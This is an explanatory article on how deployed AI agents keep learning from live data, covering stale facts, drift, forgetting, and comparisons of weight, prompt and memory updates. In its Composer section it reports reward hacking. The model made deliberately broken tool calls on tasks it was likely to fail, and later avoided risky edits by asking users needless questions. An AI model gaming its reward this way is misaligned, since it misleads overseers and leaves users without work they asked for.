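# Continual learning from live data streams in deployed AI agents

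## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to gain knowledge and skill from new data while keeping what it learned before. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in small neural networks that learn one task after another. It now matters in practice because of AI agents, programs that let a language model act through tools such as a web browser and that can work for weeks with little supervision. Such an agent may read the news, follow social media and receive reactions from the people it works for, and any of these can change how it acts later, possibly for the worse. A fact the agent relies on may stop being true (stale knowledge), its conduct may shift in ways that neither its instructions nor the evidence justify (behavioural drift), or it may accept a claim on poor evidence.

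### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts them until the output is useful, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights. The context is the text the model processes when it produces an answer, which includes instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents a person or program has added. Several developers offer contexts of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

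A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a January cutoff cannot name a minister who took office in March unless the name appears in its context. Typing the name into a chat adds it to the context but doesn't change the model's weights, so a new chat starts without it. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, still described models after deployment as "largely static" in this sense.

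A harness is an ordinary program that turns the model into an agent. It assembles the context, passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, saves files and decides when to call the model again. Repeated calls make weeks of work possible, because the model stops after responding to each one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives an example in a sponsor's notice in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Whenever his editor posts a rough cut of an interview, an agent called Grok Bot opens the transcript on its own computer and checks a file of his preferences before suggesting edits. In a design like this, a file can carry experience from one call to the next even if the weights never change.

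### The learning loop

A hypothetical agent working for a trade association follows a country's politics for four weeks. It runs every hour, reading news sites and social media and answering members' questions, and sends a briefing each morning. On day 1 the finance minister is Eva Hartog. On day 9 the prime minister replaces her with Piet Maas. On day 16 an anonymous account claims that Maas has resigned. By evening several hundred accounts have copied the claim and one newspaper's website has repeated it. On day 19 the newspaper publishes a correction saying that Maas was on leave and never resigned.

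Such an agent learns in a loop. On day 9, about five hundred items arrive. The agent selects the few that are relevant to its work and stores a line in its notes, "Maas replaced Hartog as finance minister, day 9, government announcement." On day 12, a member asks whom to write to about a tax. The harness searches the notes and adds that line to the context, and the model drafts a letter to Maas. Sometimes the agent then sees an outcome, such as a reply from the ministry or a complaint that the name is wrong, and can store that too. Often it sees no outcome. A briefing that draws no comment may have been accurate, or nobody may have opened it.

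*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the loop into similar stages (writing, organising, retrieving, revising) and adds an outer loop in which task results change the rules for handling memory. For the politics agent, the inner loop adds and edits notes, while the outer loop might add a rule that the agent needs two independent sources before it records a resignation.

An update is a lasting change that experience makes to the agent's weights, instructions or memory, so looking something up is not an update by itself. Suppose that on day 9 the agent had searched for the minister's name, read an article, answered a question and kept nothing. Once that session ended, the agent would be in the same state as before the search. On day 12 it would have to search again, and if the search tool failed it would probably answer "Hartog", the name in its weights. Saving the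 note was an update because it changed the agent's memory. The distinction is slightly less clear in long sessions, because an article that stays in the context influences answers until the session ends.

An update can make the agent worse. A note on day 16 that Maas has resigned does so, even though it is just as lasting as the note from day 9. For this reason, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes judging memory by whether later actions improve, whereas many existing tests check only whether the agent can recall what it stored. In the paper's account, a stored experience can fail at four points: the note may be lost, the agent may not find it, the agent may find it but not use it, or using it may not help.

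### Streams, and two kinds of change

Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, define a data stream as an ordered and unbounded sequence

d₁, d₂, …, dₜ, dₜ₊₁, …

in which each point dₜ consists of an input Xₜ and a right answer yₜ that the learner does not know at first. A hidden process, the concept, generates these pairs with probability P(Xₜ, yₜ). Concept drift occurs when this process changes in such a way that the learner has to change too. The probability splits into two factors:

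P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | X) gives the right answer for a given input. Cossu and colleagues call it virtual drift when new kinds of input appear but the earlier answers stay right, and real drift when the right answer changes for inputs that have appeared before.

For the politics agent, let X be a question that comes up in its work and y the correct answer. If an election campaign fills the news with pensions, what people talk about has changed, so the agent faces unfamiliar questions, but what it knew about taxes still holds. When Maas replaces Hartog, the change is in what is true, and an old question has a new answer.

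| Day | Event | What people talk about | Who is finance minister? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Change of minister | Shifts to Maas | Changes from Hartog to Maas |
| 16 | False rumour, widely copied | Shifts to a resignation | Still Maas |
| 19 | Correction | Shifts again, with fewer posts | Still Maas |

The rumour on day 16 may change the discussion more than the appointment on day 9 did, although it doesn't change the facts, so an agent that infers a change in the world from the number of posts cannot tell the two days apart. Work on streaming machine learning usually assumes that the right answer yₜ arrives before the next input, so that the learner can score itself at every step. The politics agent never receives the right answer. On day 19 it gets another news item, from a newspaper that was wrong three days earlier, and has to judge how far to trust it.

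By the definitions above, an agent that stores a date with each fact turns some real drift into virtual drift, because the new fact then adds to the old one instead of contradicting it. The answer to "Who is finance minister?" changes on day 9, but the answer to "Who was finance minister on day 5?" remains Hartog.

Changes also differ in speed and reach. Cossu and colleagues call a drift abrupt when it happens at once, as with the appointment of Maas, and gradual when old and new overlap for a time. The drift would be gradual if customs duties moved from one ministry to another over several months while both offices still answered letters, and for a while either address could be right. A drift can also be recurring. If Hartog returned to her post, an agent that had deleted everything about her would have to start over. The number of answers affected can range from a handful, when a new minister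 is appointed, to hundreds, when a new government takes office.

The drift described so far is change in the world and the data stream. Behavioural drift is change in how the agent itself behaves, and it can happen even when the world stays the same.

### Forgetting, and the tension between stability and plasticity

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the first set correctly. Both sets relied on the same weights, so adjusting the weights for the second set disrupted the answers to the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it still affects large language models when developers train them only on new material.

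Researchers call the underlying trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system that changes readily (high plasticity) loses old knowledge, while one that resists change (high stability) fails to take in the new. Cossu and colleagues describe two research fields that favour opposite sides. Streaming machine learning aims to adapt quickly to present conditions and lets old knowledge go, even if it has to be relearned later. Continual learning, in the field's narrower sense of the term, protects old knowledge and mostly assumes that new material will not contradict it. Neither suits the politics agent, which has to stop giving Hartog's name on day 9 but still remember the budget timetable, the committee members and how to write a briefing. Some forgetting is therefore desirable, because the agent should not treat both facts as current when a new one contradicts an old one.

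Keeping notes outside the model protects its weights, but learning new information can still interfere with retaining the old. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes "functional forgetting", in which an old note still exists but ranks too low in the search results to reach the context. By day 28 the politics agent may hold a hundred notes on Maas, most of them about the rumour, and its searches may never return the plain line from day 9.

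### What is in use in December 2026

Public assistants now routinely save memories. ChatGPT began saving short notes in April 2024, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that has since taken over much of this work. The process goes through past chats and writes a summary that later chats draw on. It also revises the summary over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore in July is later recorded as a trip the user has taken. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can also include the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. An inbox is a live data stream because other people add to it whether or not the user is watching. Anthropic's Claude, according to Transformer, stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed, while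 its weights stay unchanged.

Continuous weight updates are much rarer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced a public flagship model whose weights change continuously with use. According to *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by the retailer Basenor, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements from use and feedback when xAI released a test version of Grok 4.2 in February 2026. It is unclear from this promise whether the weights change or something around them does.

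The clearest documented case comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions in early 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts the reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, checks the new version for lost abilities and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor built two later versions, Composer 2 and 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so a company can do this kind of training without having trained a large model from scratch. Composer is still some way from an agent that learns from its own stream, because it learns from many users' pooled interactions and its weights stay fixed between releases.

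### Whether the weights have to change at all

Some researchers doubt that anything more is necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that training on a wide range of data and tasks gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and that the model can learn the rest in context. He compared learning in context to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. His main evidence was programming, where a model can read a company's code into its context and start on work that a new employee might need six months to prepare for. He thought training and in-context learning might be enough for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses", though he was not certain. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of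 solving it within a year or two.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself serves as a written memory of the work. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he has found no comparable way to help a model get better at the job. Much of the dispute is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge can be written down. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that developers use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to run models for users. He says the models learn almost nothing from this, although use reveals mistakes and working practices that no training exercise contains. He argues that an ever-growing context cannot absorb all this, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner to generalise.

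The compression argument is weaker than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that a model can easily recite a fact that training has freshly written into its weights but has more trouble reasoning with it. The argument about size is stronger. At a rough estimate, the politics agent reads 500 items a day of 1,000 tokens each, which would fill a two-million-token context in four days and come to 14 million tokens in four weeks. Its notes, at twenty a day of 100 tokens each, come to only 56,000 tokens in four weeks and fit easily. A long context can therefore hold the notes the agent chose to keep but not everything it read, and any mistakes in that choice persist.

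Opinion remains split. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that its absence is a major obstacle. Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra still treated the problem as open in September 2026, when he told Patel what might hold AI back over the next ten years. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* maintains that an agent can keep learning without continuous changes to its weights. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) advocate combining a memory for fast learning with rare, careful weight updates that distil what the memory has accumulated. They argue that a permanently frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or its users' needs, and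 that performance falls as contexts grow longer. Amodei regards the drop in performance with longer contexts as an engineering problem.

Recent experiments don't clearly support either side. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of update under one procedure and found that the appropriate kind depends on the pattern of change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) recommends studying context and weights together. In the politics example, an agent can record the appointment of Maas in one line of notes. The ability to recognize which accounts merely copy one another is harder to write down, and the case for changing the weights is strongest for skills like this.

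## Three places to store what is learned: weights, instructions and memory

An agent can store a lesson in its weights, its instructions or its memory. The harness places the instructions, also called the system prompt, in the context at every call. A note in memory enters the context only when the harness retrieves it. The weights affect every answer, but nobody can identify a lesson by reading them. Where a lesson is stored therefore affects how many later answers it can influence and how easily a person can find and remove it.

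### Changing the weights

The most direct way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning on examples. A developer might pair the question "Who is finance minister?" with the answer "Piet Maas". A training program works out how probable the model makes each token of that answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

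in which θ stands for the weights, x for the question and yₜ for token number t of the right answer. The formula has no term for the budget timetable or anything else the model already knew, which is why fine-tuning on new material alone can cause forgetting. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A cheaper variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights as they are and trains a small set of extra ones, which a developer can later detach.

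In self-distillation, the model learns from a version of itself. The student learns to match the probabilities that this teacher gives to every possible next token, instead of learning a single right one. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]

where v runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when teacher and student agree exactly. In the original form of a method called SDFT, the teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its context, so training moves into the weights something the model could already do when shown how. The teacher can also be an earlier copy of the model, which holds the student close to its previous answers while it takes in new material.

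Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and the model comes up with the answers itself. In a common version called GRPO, the model produces a group of answers to one question, a program gives each a reward r, and each answer receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally, and a model that has never seen news of the appointment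 would hardly ever guess "Maas".

### Changing the text around the model

Prompt rewriting changes an agent's instructions but not its weights. GEPA runs the current prompt on some tasks, then has a language model read the records of what went wrong and write a revised prompt. It scores the candidate prompts on a small set of test tasks and keeps the best one. ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a playbook of short entries, such as "check the date of an announcement before citing it", and adds or removes single entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook.

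Saving notes is simpler, and the difficulty lies in finding them again. Most systems convert each note and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. A usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The harness then puts the closest note, or the closest ten, into the context. Cosine similarity depends on what a text is about. It carries no information about whether a note is true, still current or useful for the task.

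| | Changing weights | Rewriting instructions | Saving notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, once enough examples have accumulated | Seconds for one new rule, longer if the method tests many candidates | Immediate |
| Cost | Specialised processors, plus tests for lost abilities | Model calls for testing and rewriting, and a longer prompt at every call | A model call or two per note, plus search |
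| Inspection | Only by testing the model's answers | A person can read the whole prompt | A person can read any note, though hardly thousands |
| Reversal | Restore an earlier copy and lose everything learned since | Restore an earlier version or delete one rule | Delete the note |

The newsletter Gradient Flow draws the same contrast in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* It counts more than 20 startups built on some form of continual learning, and it expects edits to memory and instructions to spread first because they are comparatively cheap, readable and reversible. Before a company lets a deployed model change its own weights, it also has to deal with privacy, poisoning (someone planting harmful training data) and how to undo a bad change.

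Storing what is learned as text is not always cheap. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of several complete systems. ACE was the most expensive, at $62.80 for a full run, but ranked only tenth by how much it learned. Training a small model can cost less than people expect. Each training stage in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took at most an hour on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Deleting a note also doesn't undo all its effects if the agent has already sent letters or written further notes that rely on it.

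### One procedure for eight methods

Researchers usually test each kind of update with different tasks and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, tested eight methods with one procedure. All began with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. GEPA and ACE changed only text. Plain fine-tuning and SDFT learned from examples, and SDFT used the model's previous version as the teacher. GRPO and SDPO learned from rewards. SDPO makes the model's better-scored answers more probable relative to its worse ones. The other two methods compress text. Cartridges trains a compact stand-in for a long document and loads it before each question, while In-place TTT adjusts some weights as it processes an input and resets them before the next.

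The learner passes through stages 1 to K in a fixed order and makes one round of updates at each. After every stage, the researchers test it on all the stages, including those it hasn't reached. The result is a table R(i, j), the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, with R(0, j) for the untouched model. These invented numbers show a case with three stages:

| | Test on stage 1 | Test on stage 2 | Test on stage 3 |
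|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After stage 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| After stage 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| After stage 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Backward transfer is the average change in a stage's accuracy between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence:

BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

In the example it is ½ · [(0.45 − 0.60) + (0.50 − 0.55)] = −0.10, so the learner lost ten percentage points on average on what it had learned earlier. Forward transfer is the change in accuracy on a stage before the learner has trained on it:

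FWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ₌₂ᴷ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)]

Here it is ½ · [(0.44 − 0.40) + (0.36 − 0.30)] = +0.05, a small benefit from earlier stages. Both figures need to be read with the rest of the table. A method that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, so it looks perfectly stable. If a fact changes between stages, a learner that correctly replaces "Hartog" with "Maas" loses points on the old test.

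### What worked for which kind of change

In the test on unrelated tasks, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent during finance training, but the score fell nearly all the way back after the switch to biology because the method kept editing a prompt shared by every task. ACE was slightly more stable, but its score also fell after the switch. The two compression methods learned little. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above those of the untouched model. An earlier version of the model is a useful teacher here because its knowledge of tools and finance has not become outdated.

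The test on changed facts used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November and 1 December 2025, and 1 January and 1 February 2026. The researchers compared each copy with the next and extracted facts whose answer had changed, 500 a month for training and 50 for testing. They also tested 50 facts that stayed the same throughout, such as a person's place of death, and never appeared in the training questions. An answer counted as right if its words overlapped enough with those of the correct answer.

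GEPA learned the changed facts fastest, scoring 0.18 on those from the first month and 0.24 on those from the third, the best results of any method. It can write a new fact into the prompt in one step, whereas weight training shifts probabilities gradually. But its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA chose prompts only by their score on changed facts, so nothing in the selection process penalized edits that harmed stable ones. The old facts were still in the weights, but the new text was in the context for every question, including unrelated ones.

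SDFT did worst on stable facts, where its score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to the paper, this happened because training tried to reconcile the new facts with the model's earlier answers. If the teacher gives "Hartog" a probability of 90 per cent and the new example calls for "Maas", the student learns a compromise. Since the same weights also store other names, the adjustment can disturb answers about ministers who are still in office. GRPO did best among the weight methods. Its rewards push the model towards a right answer without also pulling it towards an outdated one. It averaged 1.6 points above the untouched model on changed facts, peaking at 6.2 points in the second month, and its score on stable facts did not fall.

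These differences are small in absolute terms. On a test of 50 facts, SDFT lost seven or eight, GEPA lost three, and GRPO gained less than one on average. The researchers also found that many supposed changes were only reformatted names or reordered lists. They built a cleaner version of the test that used a language model to filter out such edits and gave partial credit for partly right answers. In that version, SDFT no longer damaged stable facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. SDPO and GRPO both scored about 0.22 in the last month, up from 0.17 for SDPO. Noisy data and strict scoring may therefore explain much of the corruption by self-distillation. The noise is realistic, though, because an agent on a live stream receives many edits and reposts that contain no new facts.

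Weight training may also have been too short for the model to memorise hundreds of separate facts, since one pass through 500 examples in batches of 32 updates the weights only about 16 times. The paper also lists the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, training could raise the score only indirectly.

The ranking changed when the signal was weak. The model had to predict from the text of a US company's annual report, or 10-K, whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained year by year on filings from 2015 to 2020, about 500 per year. The untouched model was right about half the time, no better than chance. GRPO got worse on both past and future years. A share price may rise for reasons unrelated to the filing, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess. GEPA filled its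 prompt with generic advice on financial analysis, and ACE fitted past years better but failed on future ones. With SDFT, accuracy on future years climbed to about 0.62, while Cartridges stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. Staying close to an earlier version averages out some of the noise, although it was a handicap when facts had changed.

Fewer future years remain to test on as training advances, and by the end only the 50 filings from 2020 are left. A result of 0.62 on 50 filings has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it doesn't clearly differ from chance.

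In chains of web actions, each step the agent took changed the situation it faced next. In a copy of Gmail, for example, it had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. A chain succeeded only if a program confirmed every step. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-8B failed every chain longer than one step before training. After fine-tuning on successful runs by larger models, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. The researchers tried only these two methods, and on different models, so the results can't show whether instructions or weights are the better place to store what is learned. The fine-tuned model also learned from stronger models' experience instead of its own.

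All these results, except those from the larger model in the web test, come from one 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off. A stronger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant parts of a long prompt, which would reduce the damage from prompt rewriting. It may also produce right answers more often, which would give reinforcement learning more correct answers to learn from. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns against treating its results as a ranking of methods. The finding most likely to carry over is that an update method has a built-in tendency to keep or replace old answers, which helps with one kind of change and hurts with another.

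### Stronger models and plain histories

Asawa and colleagues tested models that were much stronger, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one of their six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. It can save effort later by remembering what it has worked out, until the database changes halfway through and some of that knowledge becomes stale. To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system twice on every problem, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. Their normalised gain is

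gain = (score with experience − score from fresh start) / (maximum score − score from fresh start)

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1.00, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent.

The simplest design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, had the highest gain, at 25.4 per cent. When the same model kept a notepad and updated it at every step, the gain was 18.2 per cent, and ACE's gain was 8.6 per cent. Notes leave out detail, and the model has to decide what to keep before it knows which details later questions will need. The result favours Amodei's view that much of this learning can happen in context, but only for tasks whose whole history fits there. Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept an early wrong conclusion after feedback had contradicted it.

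### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and notes

The eight-method comparison did not include an ordinary store of retrieved notes. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a store with two ways of rewriting instructions, all on Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights. The store, ReasoningBank, saves a lesson from each finished task and retrieves only the most similar one for a new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the notes and the harness's code, and it accepts an edit only if the agent then does better on the current kind of task.

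Each agent worked through blocks of 50 tasks and learned after each task only whether it had succeeded. Nobody told it when a new block began. The study, published in October 2026, covered four kinds of shift:

- **Topic:** the agent answers questions about one database, then another, then a third.
- **Workflow:** the tools stay the same but the right procedure changes. At first users leave out necessary details and the agent has to ask for them. Later they supply everything, and needless questions cost points.
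- **Domain:** the agent moves from simulated science experiments to software tools and then to a database.
- **Compound:** changes of topic, domain and workflow follow one another in a single stream.

The researchers defined plasticity as the gain on a kind of task by the end of its own block, compared with the agent's starting accuracy. Stability is zero at best. It falls when training on other tasks lowers accuracy on a kind of task, whether before its own block has begun or after it has ended. Averaged over the four shifts, in percentage points, the results were:

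| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank (notes) | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA (prompt) | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness (prompt, notes and code) | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

All three agents improved on average, but none learned strongly without getting worse at something else. GEPA's rules affected every later task, whether they helped or hurt. In the compound stream, the agent worked on databases first, and its prompt filled with instructions to explore files and test queries. Because these steered it towards looking things up, its accuracy at asking users for missing details fell by 6.8 points before it had seen any tasks of that kind. When those tasks arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases, totalling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034. A four-point gain on one database was gone by the end of the stream.

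The workflow shift did the most damage. At first the agent asked for missing details in roughly 5 per cent of the cases that required it. Training with GEPA raised that rate to 29.8 per cent and improved accuracy by 15.5 points. In the next block, users supplied everything, and GEPA rewrote the rule about asking into nearly its opposite. The rate fell to 11.2 per cent, and only 2.5 points of the accuracy gain remained. Each rule was right in its own setting, but the prompt needed a condition to distinguish the two, and GEPA didn't find one.

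Notes avoid this kind of overwriting because adding one leaves the others intact. When the domains were far apart, ReasoningBank's search never returned a note from the wrong domain once the agent had notes from the right one, and the agent forgot nothing. Before then, every search returned a note from another kind of task, because the program always inserted the nearest match, however distant. Requiring a minimum similarity would remove some of these notes. It would not help with the workflow shift, where requests that lacked details looked almost the same as requests that included them. The average similarity of a request's nearest match was 0.84 in both groups. By the end, 52 per cent of the requests that lacked details retrieved a note from the opposite workflow, and the agent's gain on them fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. The politics agent would have the same trouble if two members asked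 for a letter to the tax office in nearly the same words and only one remembered to give a reference number.

A live stream mixes subjects from hour to hour, unlike blocks of 50 similar tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran the compound tasks in random order. ReasoningBank's final gain barely changed, from 2.8 to 2.3 points, while GEPA's dropped from 5.8 to 0.9 because rules for four kinds of task had to share the limited space in one prompt. For an agent that reads a mixed stream, this result is a stronger argument for notes than the averages in the table.

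*AGENTCL*, a test framework released in June (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), had broadly similar results. The researchers tested several memory designs on streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks. They built some streams so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and left this to chance in others. In the streams built for reuse, agents learned clearly better with some memory designs than with others. Where reuse was left to chance, memory often brought limited gains and sometimes made the agent worse. Both studies found that saved experience can do harm when it doesn't suit the next task. *AGENTCL* also gives a reason for caution about good results, since a test whose tasks fit together neatly will make memory look more useful than it is. It covers only memory, so it can't confirm the findings about rewritten prompts.

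Two further results suggest partial remedies. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) stored lessons about repairing code by type of task and retrieved them only for tasks of that type. With everything else equal, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 pairs of streams with random task orders, the agent scored 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with no updates, so the shared memory was slightly worse than never learning anything. This remedy depends on knowing each task's type, information that Chen and colleagues withheld from their agents. The other remedy is to check old abilities before accepting a change. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, found that successive improvements added up only when the optimisation loop included such checks. Meta-Harness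 tested its edits only on the current kind of task, and in the compound stream it accepted an edit that told the agent to act at once, which undid an earlier rule about asking first.

### MetaClaw: written rules by day, weight training when the user is away

Some systems store what they learn in more than one place. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does office work on a computer and updates both its instructions and its weights. When the agent fails at a task, a language model examines the record and writes a short rule, called a skill, such as "create a backup before modifying a file". This takes seconds, and the harness adds the rule to the prompt whenever a similar task comes up. Over days, the system also collects records of its work and trains LoRA weights by reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the steps. Because swapping in new weights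 interrupts the service, training runs only during the user's sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or while the user's calendar shows a meeting.

Updates to the weights and updates to the instructions can interfere with each other. Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup, and the system writes a rule against doing so. Training the weights on the old failure would then penalise the agent for a mistake that the rule had already corrected. MetaClaw therefore labels each record with the version of the rules then in force and discards older records whenever the rules change.

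The test covered 44 simulated workdays with 934 questions. One part consisted of 30 days of increasingly hard work with many interdependent steps, and the other of 14 days of tasks that mostly required following conventions, such as date formats. After each question, the agent was told how it had done. File tasks passed only if the output met every requirement. The unchanged model served as the comparison.

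| Model and version | Accuracy, 30 days | File tasks passed, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | File tasks passed, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, written rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, unchanged | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, written rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, rules and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

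Written rules helped both models with questions about procedure. They did not help Kimi K2.5 on the harder file tasks, where it passed 2 per cent with or without them. In one case, Kimi had the rule for writing dates in its prompt but still left out a required part of the record, and it got the whole file right only after weight training. This supports the idea that skills in carrying out a task are harder to write down than facts or conventions. The training also slightly lowered Kimi's accuracy on multiple-choice questions as it improved at handling files.

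The size of the gains is weak evidence of how much the system would help in a real office. Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and they caution that the figures may not transfer to production work. Most often, the system learned rules about date formats, backups and file names, which recur throughout the test. On the last and hardest days, all five versions had similarly low accuracy. Only the weaker model received weight training, so it is unknown how much a stronger one would gain from it. The politics agent would also lack the corrections that MetaClaw received after each question.

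### Composer: retraining on the reactions of real users

Cursor trains the weights of its Composer model with real users rather than simulated ones, because it can simulate a computer well but not the person giving the instructions. Jackson and colleagues report a comparison between users who received a retrained version of Composer 1.5 and users who did not. With the retrained version, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent sooner. These improvements are modest, but they may add up for a company that can release a new version every few hours. Short cycles also ensure that the training data come from nearly the same version of the model that is about to be updated. The signal from users is noisy and the method needs large batches, so a single user's agent would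 have far too little data.

The reward only approximates what users want, and Composer twice learned to exploit the difference. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This looked like good behaviour in any single conversation, since a clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request. But the overall share of responses that contained edits fell steeply, and Cursor changed the reward to stop this.

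## Stale knowledge: facts that expire without notice

Stale knowledge is something an agent relies on that was true when the agent learned it but no longer is. In the politics example, an agent that still addresses letters to Eva Hartog as finance minister on day 12 has stale knowledge. An agent that never learned the minister's name is ignorant, and one that accepted the rumour of Piet Maas's resignation is in error, because the claim was never true. If an update wipes out the date of the budget debate while that date still holds, the agent has forgotten it. Staleness is harder to notice than ignorance because a missing name may prompt a search, whereas an agent with an outdated name can answer as fluently as it did when the name was right.

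### Four places where an old fact survives

The model's weights may still contain the name "Hartog", and the agent will write to her if nothing in its context names Maas. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo2 models, without search, on 18 recurring facts such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the current answer for 4 per cent of prompts and an outdated one for 81 per cent. Larger models probably do better, but they also have a training cutoff.

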